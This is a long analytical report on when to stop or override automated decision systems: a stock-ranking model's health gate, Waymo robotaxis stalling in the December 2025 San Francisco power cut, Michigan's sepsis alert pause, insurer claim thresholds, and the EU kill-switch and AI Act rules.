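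Sanderink tested the alarm on 39 breakdowns, each defined as the start of a run of at least three days on which the five-day average of RankIC was in the lowest 30% of its earlier range. The early alarm had an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.714 for the slow moving average (95% interval for the difference, 0.03 to 0.13). Its false alarm rate was slightly higher, at 9.9% compared with 8.6%. In the test period, the AUROCs were 0.775 for the early alarm and 0.685 for the moving average.

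This is better evidence than the gate's headline figure because the target is the start of a breakdown rather than just the latest value of the series being averaged. The alarm still agrees with the target partly by construction, since the first 5 days are part of the 20-day returns that define a breakdown. That is not a flaw in itself, because someone using the alarm would have the same partial returns and could use them to stop opening new positions before the old ones closed.

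The early alarm also helped with breakdowns that did not follow unusual drift in the inputs. The drift measure had not been above normal before 23 of the 39 breakdowns, and Sanderink compared the alarms on the 21 of these that occurred before 2024. With the same allowance for false alarms, the early alarm caught 10 and the slow average caught 5. On days around these breakdowns, the early alarm had an AUROC of 0.760 and the drift measure had 0.393. Sanderink notes that the drift comparison is partly circular, because the study selected these breakdowns for their lack of drift.

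When both alarms caught the same breakdown, the early one came a median of 25 trading days sooner. That median covers at most five breakdowns, because the slow average caught only five. Early returns can explain only 15 of the 25 days. The other 10 probably come from the smoothing, because the early alarm halves the weight of old results every 10 days and the slow average every 30. Making the slow average discount old results faster might close some of the gap, but it would add noise.

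Even the early alarm missed 11 of the 21 breakdowns. Sanderink did not use it to switch the simulated portfolio on and off, so its effect on returns is unknown. It would have to perform much better than the existing gate to justify staying out of the market as often.

### Small declines and a list made with hindsight

Sanderink also estimated how long it would take to be reasonably sure that the model had lost some of its skill. The calculation looks for a fall of 0.028 in RankIC, which is about a third of the model's normal level. The number of days needed is

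4V/Δ² × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ),

where V is the variance of daily RankIC, Δ is the fall to be detected and φ is the correlation between one day's RankIC and the next. The 4 comes from requiring the fall to be two standard errors. With V = 0.0116, Δ = 0.028 and φ = 0.847, the answer is about 714 trading days, or 722 before rounding the inputs. That is nearly three years.

Within the 30-day target, the smallest detectable fall is 0.137. This is more than the model's entire normal RankIC of about 0.09, so the rankings would have to become clearly worse than guessing. If everything else stayed the same, detecting the smaller fall in 30 days would take about 2,070 stocks instead of 86.

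The true delay may be longer. A variance of 0.0116 means a standard deviation of about 0.11, which is roughly what chance alone would produce with 86 stocks. But the first paper reports an average RankIC of 0.064, or 0.353 times the standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of 0.18. Using that figure would nearly triple the delay. Some of the extra variation may be real change in the model's skill, in which case the true delay lies somewhere between the two estimates.

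The gate reacts within weeks because it requires less evidence than this. It closes on a dip of half a standard deviation, and many such dips are noise, which largely explains why half of the skipped days were good. Requiring more evidence would reduce the false closures but let real declines run for longer, and with so few stocks, no setting avoids both problems. Sanderink concludes that the data cannot support a system that times trades or moves money between models based on changes in model skill.

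Sanderink drew up the list of stocks with hindsight, which is another reason to doubt the results. The portfolio passes the study's many statistical tests of whether the profits could be due to chance, but all of these tests take the list as given. The portfolio would also pass them if the profits came from picking stocks already known to have done well.

Choosing the stocks with hindsight could bias the results for or against the gate. If hindsight inflated the portfolio's profits, it also inflated the cost of holding cash, so a gate would look less costly on a more realistic portfolio. But a list of companies that survived and grew may also contain fewer lasting failures than a real investor would meet, which would give the gate fewer chances to help. Sanderink suggests repeating the study with stocks chosen by rules an investor could have followed at the time, such as past membership of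 an independent AI index.

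## Records of deployed systems that held back or were switched off

Sanderink's gate closed only in a simulation, where stopping affects nobody. When a company takes its taxis off the road or a hospital turns off an alarm, stopping changes what happens next. Three real systems have records detailed enough to examine: Waymo's driverless taxis during a power cut, a sepsis alarm at the University of Michigan's hospital, and a later version of Sanderink's stock model in paper trading, which uses live prices but no real money.

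### Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car is designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop and take its turn. If its software is uncertain, the car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, then waits for the answer. In that case the car declines to decide a single crossing, much as the insurer's system declines to decide a claim and passes it to staff.

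Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) adds that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above usual. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

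The city had trouble with the cars before then. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the first firefighters to reach the substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews. The agency counted 42 separate reports of problems with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because staff were too busy to write everything down.

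Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, or about 1.9 per car. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were up to 64. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

The 1,593 stops include ordinary delays, such as waiting behind another stopped vehicle. Waymo gave no figure for a normal Saturday, so it is unclear how many of the stops were due to dark traffic lights. Waymo also declined to tell the city how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic.

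### How careful cars overloaded a shared fallback

Asking for help is sensible for one car, because a wrong move at a junction could kill someone and a short wait normally does little harm. But when many cars ask at once, the team answering them can be overwhelmed. Suppose each of 829 cars independently has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute. The team would get about 8 requests a minute on average and rarely more than 17, so if it can answer 20, it would almost always keep up. In a power cut, the same problem affects every car. If the chance rises to 10%, the team would get about 83 requests a minute, four times as many as it can answer.

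The queue also changes when each car should ask for help. Under Chow's rule, a car should ask when its chance of making a mistake is greater than the harm from asking divided by the harm from a mistake. Suppose a mistake is 10,000 times as bad as a ten-second wait. If answers take ten seconds, a car should ask whenever its chance of a mistake is above 1 in 10,000. If answers take five minutes and the harm from waiting grows in proportion, it should ask only when the chance is above 30 in 10,000. A car still using a threshold set on an ordinary day will then ask far too often.

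Even this calculation leaves out the delay that each request causes for every other car, and a waiting car can block a bus or an ambulance. The best threshold for the fleet is therefore looser than the best one for a single car whose requests don't affect others.

The available numbers do not fully explain the backlog. In a later post, Waymo (2026) said that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If the 7,000 crossings had been spread evenly from noon to 6 p.m., there would have been about 19 a minute. Even if each had taken a minute of an assistant's time, only about 19 of the 70 assistants would have been busy at once.

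The result is very different if the crossings were bunched. If half of them fell in the last hour, there were about 58 a minute. At a minute each, they would have used 83% of the team's capacity, before counting requests from other cities. The waiting factor would be about 5 by the queueing formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, ρ/(1 − ρ). Seven more requests a minute would raise it to 13, and above 70 a minute the queue would keep growing.

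Waymo has not said how many requests its cars made, how long each took to answer or how many assistants were working that evening. The team may have been too small, the answers may have been too slow, or too many requests may have arrived in a short time. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to say.

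Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology and law, pointed to pictures of stopped robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services became overloaded too. Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests from its cars.

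When the hotline failed, police officers and firefighters moved some of the cars themselves. Waymo knew of two such cases, and the city documented at least four. The power cut had already made the emergency services busier. Dispatchers received 3,978 emergency calls that day, up from an average of 2,785, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%. The remote assistants, the hotline and the emergency crews might each have coped with a few stalled cars on an ordinary day, but the power cut strained all three at once.

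Hiring more remote assistants would shorten the wait, but some answers would still be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into an incident in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

### Stopping the fleet

People decided to suspend the service, and Waymo's accounts of why differ. In its blog post, Waymo said it paused as the outage continued and officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. In its filing, it cited the backlog and the congestion. At the hearing, the company also said the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

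The mayor, Daniel Lurie, may also have prompted the decision. According to an article reposted by Lightsource, he said he called a Waymo chief executive that Saturday and asked for the cars to be removed immediately. None of these accounts gives the time of the call, so it is unclear whether Waymo would have stopped when it did without his request.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets. The city received the most reports between 6 p.m. and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. The insurer can stop its system instantly because undecided claims can stay where they are. Taxis have to drive somewhere to park, and on the way they may have to cross the same dark junctions and ask the same assistants for help. Some cars also had passengers. Waymo's incident-response manager told the hearing that the company hadn't cancelled trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders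 to their destinations safely.

This delay is a reason to stop a fleet before its human assistants reach capacity. If the insurer's adjusters fall behind, the insurer can stop sending them claims until they catch up, but Waymo's assistants still had to help cars get off the road. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

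Waymo has since made changes at both levels. For the whole system, a sudden rise in requests about dark lights now alerts the company. This alarm pools signals from single cars. Pooling worked poorly for detecting errors in the stock model, but this alarm is meant to detect overload, which the number of requests measures directly, so Waymo doesn't have to wait to see which crossings went wrong.

Waymo can now mark a region as being without power. Individual cars there don't need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights, the company's Chinmay Jain said, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue for assistance, but it also removes a safety check. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often assistants used to stop cars from making mistakes, and Waymo gives no figure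 for this in either of its accounts.

Both changes are designed for power cuts, but other events can also affect many cars at once. ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes gridlock involving Waymo cars during the city's Fourth of July celebrations. Afterwards, Lurie asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

Regulators can also order a system to stop. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The order falls between a threshold on single cases and a switch for the whole system, since it rules out a whole type of road but not all driving.

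### Sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the alerts for all its patients after nurses reported getting too many of them. The pause came three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

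Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, tested whether the number of alerts had risen. They took the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, and counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, at most once per patient per day. The table gives daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined.

| Week starting | Patients | Alerts a day | Alerts as a share of patients |
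|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%, which is consistent with the nurses' complaints. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied more at the smaller ones.

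Hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average, but this can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be a rate of 14%. The actual rate was 21%, about 410 more alerts a day. The extra alerts must have come from new patients or from higher scores among the kinds of patients who were there before.

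The threshold worked as designed, since a fixed threshold produces more alerts when patients get sicker. If each hospital had flagged the highest-scoring 9% of its patients, there would have been only about 600 alerts a day in the third week. That would have taken less of the nurses' time, but the hospitals would have flagged fewer patients just as more of them were seriously ill.

As with Waymo's requests for help, each alert might be reasonable by itself but take attention away from other patients. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts. Wong and colleagues point out that accurate alerts can be disruptive when hospitals are short of staff.

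The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so it is unknown whether they had become less accurate. The model might have been flagging COVID-19 patients who did not have sepsis, or correctly flagging many more patients in danger. Even correct alerts might not have been useful, because many hospital procedures for sepsis assume a bacterial infection and may not suit a patient with a virus.

A separate study, summarised by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, found that the model was already performing badly before the pandemic. In records from 2018 and 2019, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis (67%) while sending alerts for 18% of patients. If the 18% applies to all 38,455 stays, only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. The study defined sepsis differently from the developer, which may account for some of the misses.

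So the hospital stopped the alerts because of the workload, although the errors were already a reason to stop them. A gate with a fixed limit on missed cases might have closed a year or more earlier. A gate like Sanderink's, which compares a model with its own usual results, might never have closed, because poor results were usual for this model.

Staff complaints reveal problems quickly because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis before complaining. Like the insurer's appeals, though, they reveal only one kind of error. Nurses notice alerts that waste their time, but they have no alert to complain about when the system misses a case of sepsis.

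### The stock model in April 2026

Sanderink's *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* also includes a log of the stock-ranking model in paper trading during March and April 2026, more than a year after the simulation ended. The model re-ranked the stocks each week. This version used the gate score for alerts and for sizing positions, but the score could not force the portfolio into cash. A separate automatic rule could cut the size of the whole portfolio.

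That rule used the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far an input has moved from its values in the training data. The PSI is the sum of (a − e) × ln(a/e) over bands of values, where a is the band's current share of values and e is its share in the training data. If two bands each held half the values in training and now hold 80% and 20%, the PSI is 0.3 × ln(1.6) − 0.3 × ln(0.4), or about 0.42. Sanderink treated anything above 0.20 as a reason for review and anything above 0.50 as critical.

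The US government announced broad tariffs on 2 April. The main entries in the log are as follows.

| Date | Gate score | Other readings | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Not given | PSI of 1.93 for volatility and 1.85 for trading volume | Drift alert |
| 6 April | 0.330 | RankIC of −0.604 for the week | No gate alert |
| 13 April | 0.247 | PSI of 0.645 for trading volume | Portfolio cut to about 0.15 of its normal size |
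| 20 April | 0.249 | Average RankIC of −0.359 over two weeks | Second gate alert in a row |

A RankIC of −0.604 means the ranking was close to backwards. In March 2024, one of the worst months in the simulation, the average RankIC was −0.112. The gate score never fell below 0.20, the level at which the simulated gate would have closed, so a gate able to stop all trading would have stayed open throughout. By the gate's formula, this week moved the underlying total from about 0.27 to 0.41 standard deviations below its usual level, and the gate closes at 0.49.

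The other rule, which combined drift with recent results, triggered the cut. It acted when PSI was above 0.50 and only one of the past four weeks had a positive RankIC. A rule based on drift alone would have acted on 13 March, when PSI was nearly four times the critical level, and avoided the bad week in April. Requiring poor results as well makes false alarms from harmless changes less likely, but delays action until those results arrive.

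The portfolio was not cut until a week after the 6 April ranking, which had already failed. If the two-week average covers the weeks of 6 and 13 April, the second week's RankIC was about −0.11, so the portfolio was at full size during the far worse week and much smaller during the milder one.

The log is also a poor test of the simulated gate. In the simulation, results take 20 trading days to arrive, so the ranking of 6 April would not have affected the score until early May. But Sanderink attributes the lower score on 13 April to that week's result. Either the live version used returns over a shorter period, or something other than the new result lowered the score.

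Sanderink also replaced the model three times during the episode, on 30 March, 6 April and 7 April. One reason listed for the 6 April replacement is a bug that left two inputs blank, so some of the poor results may have come from the bug rather than from the tariffs. If the gate averaged results across all these versions, its decision about each new model depended partly on the results of the one before.

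The log also lists gate alerts among the reasons for the fourth version, which went live on 7 April. But its first recorded reading below the alert level of 0.30 is from 13 April, so at least part of the explanation may have been written after the launch.

The log has no results for single stocks. It does not record which positions had high uncertainty scores, whether the cap applied to them, or whether they did worse than the others. It cannot be used to test whether a cap would have helped in a week when the whole ranking failed.

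From 30 March to 20 April, the paper portfolio lost 13.7%, while a fund that tracks the US stock market gained 12.1%. Sanderink does not use these figures as evidence, because they cover only 15 days and the broker's records failed to match in mid-April. The log shows that the alarms went off and that one led to a cut.

### What would have happened otherwise

Waymo reacted to a queue and blocked streets, Michigan reacted to complaints, and the trading rule used drift and a few weeks of returns. None of these systems was stopped by a count of its own wrong decisions over a long period. The signals used arrive sooner than full outcomes, and those in the Waymo and Michigan cases also measure the burden on other people, which a count of errors would miss.

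Each stop came after the trouble had begun. Waymo's came about an hour after the surge, Michigan's three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient, and the stock model's after a week. The records don't show whether stopping sooner would have been better, because none of them allows a comparison between what happened and what would have happened if the system had stopped earlier or kept running.

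Shadow operation cannot show what would have happened had Waymo acted differently, because a parked car does not reach junctions or block ambulances. Stopping at 3 p.m. might have kept the streets clearer, or it might have sent hundreds of cars to park at once. Letting the cars cross without first sending a request might have shortened the queue and caused a crash. The power cut also disrupted traffic by itself, and SFMTA acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the outage.

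With the sepsis model in shadow operation, the hospital could keep calculating scores and count the alerts that staff would have received. It could not tell whether a nurse would have acted on an alert, or whether the patient would have lived as a result. Comparing Michigan with the other three health systems might help if they kept their alerts on, but Wong and colleagues had no data on patients' outcomes, and the hospitals differed in size and in how their alert rates changed.

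The stock model is the easiest case to check, because anyone with the rankings and the prices can calculate what a small portfolio would have earned at full size. But that comparison would cover only one three-week episode, in which the model was changing and the trading records were unreliable. Even an exact result would be weak evidence of whether the rule helps on average.

These records also can't show how often stopping is the right decision, because the cases are not a representative sample. People investigated the taxis and the sepsis alerts because something had visibly gone wrong. A company that switches off a sound model by mistake may never find out, and one whose threshold works without incident has little reason to publish a report.

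Planned trials could provide better evidence. A hospital with too many alerts could first turn them off in a few randomly chosen wards and compare patients there with those in other wards. This design would work badly for cars that share a team of assistants. If half the cars stopped asking for help, the other half would get faster answers, so both groups would benefit and the comparison would understate the effect. Waymo would instead have to apply one rule to its whole fleet in some power cuts and another rule in others, and large power cuts are too rare for this to give an answer soon.

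## Monitoring rules and legal duties at the two levels

The public records of Waymo's power cut and Michigan's sepsis alerts lack figures that would help judge whether the systems should have stopped sooner. The insurer can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what to record about each claim and about the model as a whole.

### What to measure on single claims

Coverage is the easiest figure to monitor, because the insurer knows it the same day. If the system has an 80% chance of deciding each of 1,000 independent claims in a day, the number it declines to decide will vary around 200 with a standard deviation of about 13, so 240 would be very unusual. Real claims share causes such as weather, which makes the daily count vary more, so the insurer should set its limits from the variation in past counts.

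Selective risk takes longer to measure and is easier to get wrong. The insurer has to check a random sample that includes payments, since nobody appeals a mistaken payment. It also has to compare decisions of the same age. Suppose a quarter of wrong decisions lead to an appeal within ten days. Ten-day-old decisions with a true error rate of 12% will then have an apparent error rate of only 3%, which looks safe against a limit of 5%. The insurer should instead compare that 3% with the apparent rate for earlier decisions after ten days, normally 0.5%.

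The insurer also needs both figures for each group of claimants, since a threshold can lower the average error rate while raising it for a small group. If the system decides 10 of a group's claims a day, it makes about 300 decisions a month, with about 6 errors at a 2% error rate and 15 at a 5% rate. That is usually enough to notice the difference. For a group with one decided claim a day, collecting 300 decisions takes ten months. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 40 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about two groups a month will look worse when nothing has changed.

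Selective risk leaves out declined claims, so the insurer has to audit a sample of them. If the model still makes a prediction for each declined claim, the audit can show how often the model would have been wrong. In the opening example, it would have been wrong on 22% of declined claims, compared with 2% of the claims it decided. If the 22% fell towards 2%, the uncertainty score would no longer be separating risky claims from safe ones, and many reviews would be unnecessary.

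A second adjuster should do the audit without seeing the first adjuster's decision, so that the audit also measures how often staff are wrong. Rechecking 10 declined claims a day gives 300 a month. That would normally be enough to estimate the model's error rate to within 5 percentage points and, if staff get 5% wrong, their error rate to within about 2.5 points.

The insurer should also track how busy the staff are. The queueing formula used earlier gives a waiting factor of 4 at the usual 200 declined claims a day and 9 at 225. An alarm at 225 would leave some time to act before the queue starts growing without limit at 250, the kind of overload Waymo's assistants faced.

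### What to measure on the whole system

The main figure for the gate is the error rate on matured outcomes. The insurer should label it with the dates of the decisions it covers, because a manager who mistakes a two-month-old rate for the current one could miss a recent failure.

The insurer also needs to know the effective sample size, because errors made on the same day often share a cause. Suppose the correlation between errors on any two of a day's 800 decided claims is only 0.01. The formula for averages of correlated scores then gives an effective sample size of 800/(1 + 799 × 0.01), or about 89.

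At a true error rate of 2%, the standard deviation of the daily rate is then 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for independent errors. The 5% limit is only two standard deviations above the true rate, so a gate that used single days would close on roughly eight days a year even if the true rate never rose. A gate that used a five-day average would almost never do so, provided that errors on different days are independent.

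The insurer can estimate the effective sample size from its own records. If errors were independent, their daily number would vary around 16 with a standard deviation of about 4. If the actual standard deviation is 12, the variance is nine times as large, and the effective sample size is a ninth of 800, or about 89.

Overlapping returns cause the same problem for the stock model. Sanderink counts the 284 test days as about 14 independent ones. The gate's health score had an AUROC of 0.750 on those days, but its 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.85. The interval for the VIX is 0.35 to 0.65, so the two overlap slightly.

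Shadow operation can show how often the gate closes by mistake. If the model's recommendations during a closure prove as accurate as usual, the closure was a false alarm. The insurer should also record the share of time the gate is closed. Sanderink set a target of 30% to 50% of days, which would be far too high for an insurer without a fallback that can handle every claim.

A monitoring alert can lead to a review without stopping the whole system. Sanderink's specification for live monitoring includes an alert when the four-week average of weekly RankIC, measured on five-day returns, falls below 0.03. If the average stays below that level for more than three weeks, someone reviews whether to retrain the model. These limits are a design proposal, and Sanderink has not validated them on a live record.

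The insurer should write its rule for reopening the gate before the gate closes, including how it will collect new evidence and who must approve the decision. The limit for reopening should be stricter than the limit for closing. For example, the gate could close when the measured error rate rises above 5% and reopen when it falls below 3%. If both limits were 5%, a model with a true error rate near 5% would keep switching on and off by chance. Sanderink's gate has only one limit, a score of 0.20.

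### Comparing the two levels

The table gives one day's figures for four situations, in which the number of declined claims and the error rate on decided claims are each either steady or rising.

| | Error rate steady | Error rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Declined claims steady | 200 declined, 16 of 800 wrong (2%) | 200 declined, 96 of 800 wrong (12%) |
| Declined claims rising | 320 declined, 14 of 680 wrong (2%) | 320 declined, 68 of 680 wrong (10%) |

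If both figures are steady, the model and the threshold are probably working as before. But neither figure covers what staff do with declined claims, so the table would look the same if staff began making more mistakes. The insurer should therefore continue its audits and its checks on each group.

If the error rate rises while the system declines to decide about as many claims as before, this suggests that the right answers have changed but the claims have not, as after a court ruling. The insurer should first check for a fault in the outcome data, such as an appeals office recording two months of results in one week, and then sort the errors by type of claim. If 82 of the 96 errors are on 100 water-damage claims, the other 700 claims have 14 errors, still a rate of 2%. The system could send all water-damage claims to staff and go on deciding the rest, although staff would then receive 300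 claims a day and need help. If the error rate is about 12% for every type of claim, the insurer should close the gate.

If declines rise while the error rate stays at 2%, the most likely reason is that the mix of claims has become harder and the threshold is working as intended. The urgent problem is then the backlog, which grows by 70 claims a day. But a fault in the uncertainty score can produce the same figures. For example, a software update might leave one input blank and make many ordinary claims look unfamiliar.

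The insurer can distinguish these explanations by auditing the 120 extra declined claims. At the earlier prices of $50 for a review and $500 for an error, reviewing them costs $6,000 a day. If the model would have got 22% of them wrong, the reviews could prevent about 26 errors, which would have cost about $13,200. If it would have got only 2% wrong, the reviews could prevent errors costing about $1,200, and the insurer should repair the score or loosen the threshold.

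When both figures rise, the model is probably receiving claims it handles badly, and the threshold is catching only some of them. A storm that causes an unfamiliar kind of damage could have this effect, as could a ruling that also attracts new claimants. The insurer should compare the error rates on familiar and unfamiliar types of claim. If only the unfamiliar types have a high error rate, it can filter them out. If the familiar types do too, it should close the gate and use a fallback other than the adjusters, who already have more claims than they can clear.

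A fall in declined claims also needs an explanation. The claims may have become easier, or the model may be receiving more claims of a type that it gets wrong with low uncertainty scores, like the mould claims in the earlier example.

In all four situations, the two figures must describe the same days. The insurer knows today's number of declined claims today but has to wait 60 days for today's error rate. After a sudden rise in declines, it therefore cannot immediately tell whether the claims have become harder or the model is failing. Where staff can judge the right answer early, rechecking 100 of that day's decided claims would usually show which. The chance of finding six or more errors is less than 2% if the true error rate is 2%, and about 94% if it is 10%.

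The adjusters who would do this rechecking may already be behind. A sample of 30 claims, with an alarm at two or more errors, takes less of their time, but it would miss a 10% error rate about 18% of the time and give a false alarm about 12% of the time. When declines are steady, nothing prompts a recheck, so the insurer should recheck a few decided claims every day.

### Why a single health score is not enough

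A single score covering both levels can be the same on days that need different responses. Suppose the insurer's health score starts at 100, loses 1 point for every 4 extra declined claims, and loses 3 points for every percentage point added to the error rate. A day with 320 declined claims and a normal error rate scores 70, as does a day with 200 declined claims and an error rate of 12%. The insurer needs more staff on the first day and should consider closing the gate on the second. Changing the weights would not fix this, because other pairs of days would then tie.

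Sanderink excludes the uncertainty scores of individual stocks from the gate's health score, but the health score still combines past results with penalties for input drift and disagreement between models.

Suppose past results are 0.6 standard deviations below average, and drift and disagreement are each 0.3 below. With each penalty weighted by 0.3, the total is −0.6 + 0.09 + 0.09 = −0.42. This is above the closing level of about −0.49, so the gate stays open. In the earlier example, the gate closed although past results were only 0.2 below average, because drift and disagreement were high. Poor results with stable inputs are typical of a change in the right answers, so the formula is less likely to close the gate for the kind of failure that input monitors cannot detect. Because the two penalties have small weights, this affects the decision only when the total is close to the closing level.

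A combined score can still be useful for drawing someone's attention, as long as the separate figures appear next to it.

### EU rules for trading algorithms

EU law already requires firms that trade with algorithms to have controls at both levels. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses.

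Closing Sanderink's gate moves the portfolio into cash, whereas a firm that only cancels its unexecuted orders still owns the shares it has already bought. The European Commission's original text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), also requires firms to ensure through testing that they can switch off the algorithm itself when stressed markets make this necessary.

Under the same text, a firm should always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order, so it can withdraw one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

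For single orders, Article 15 requires five kinds of control. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding guide from the EU's financial markets regulator, lists them as limits on an order's price, value and volume, on the number of messages a firm sends, and on how often a strategy can repeat automatically. A hard block stops any order that breaks a limit, and traders cannot override it on their own. A soft block has a lower limit and gives a warning that a trader can override.

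ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but does not consider them compulsory. It also advises that several soft blocks together should alert the staff who monitor trading, so that warnings about single cases can trigger an alarm for the whole system.

Unlike a per-item threshold, these limits do not depend on how likely the model is to be wrong. A small order at the market price can pass even if the model's prediction is no better than chance, and a firm may block a very large order even if the prediction is correct. The limits are useful because they still reduce the harm from an order when the model is confident and wrong.

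In 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' order controls. They found that most firms had them, but practices often differed and were not always robust.

Firms must also test whether their trading systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. An insurer could apply a similar test to its fallback. If the system normally declines 200 claims a day, the fallback would have to handle 400, so staff who can clear only 250 would fail.

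The rules leave important choices to firms. According to ESMA, firms set the limits for hard blocks at their own discretion, based on factors such as their risk tolerance and market volatility. Article 12(1) describes the kill function as an emergency measure but gives no loss or error rate at which a firm must use it. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill-switch logic. Such a test could confirm that the switch works, but not that the firm would use it at the right time.

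If a firm substantially updates an algorithm before turning it back on, Article 5 requires a clear method for testing the new version and approval from a person chosen by senior management. These duties apply because of the update, so they do not clearly settle when a firm may restart an algorithm it has not changed.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI passed in 2024, also sets duties at both levels for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14(4) requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to disregard a single output and to stop the system. Article 72 requires the provider, typically the company that developed the system, to monitor it after it goes on the market.

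The ability to disregard an output is of little use if nobody has time to review it, and the insurer's staff cannot properly review all 1,000 claims a day. A per-item threshold could help by sending them the claims on which the model is least certain, although its confident mistakes would still get through. Staff who can stop the whole system also need to decide when to do so.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. That part now applies from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. It applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I.

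The postponement does not explicitly include the monitoring duty in Article 72. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

The 2026 regulation also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let providers fit monitoring to their organisation, so they may have considerable freedom to decide whether to track coverage, errors by group or the load on a fallback. They will depend on their customers for some of these figures. For example, the developer of a sepsis alarm needs information from hospitals to know whether nurses can keep up with the alerts.

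These duties do not currently apply to systems like Sanderink's. According to ESMA, the AI Act does not treat AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, although the list of such uses is open to review every year. The insurer would have to check whether Annex III covers its claims decisions.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are also exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If a provider has sold one unit before that date, it can go on selling the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

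This exemption could discourage companies from repairing their models. After its gate closes, a company could restart the old model without taking on the high-risk duties, but a thorough redesign could make all of them apply.
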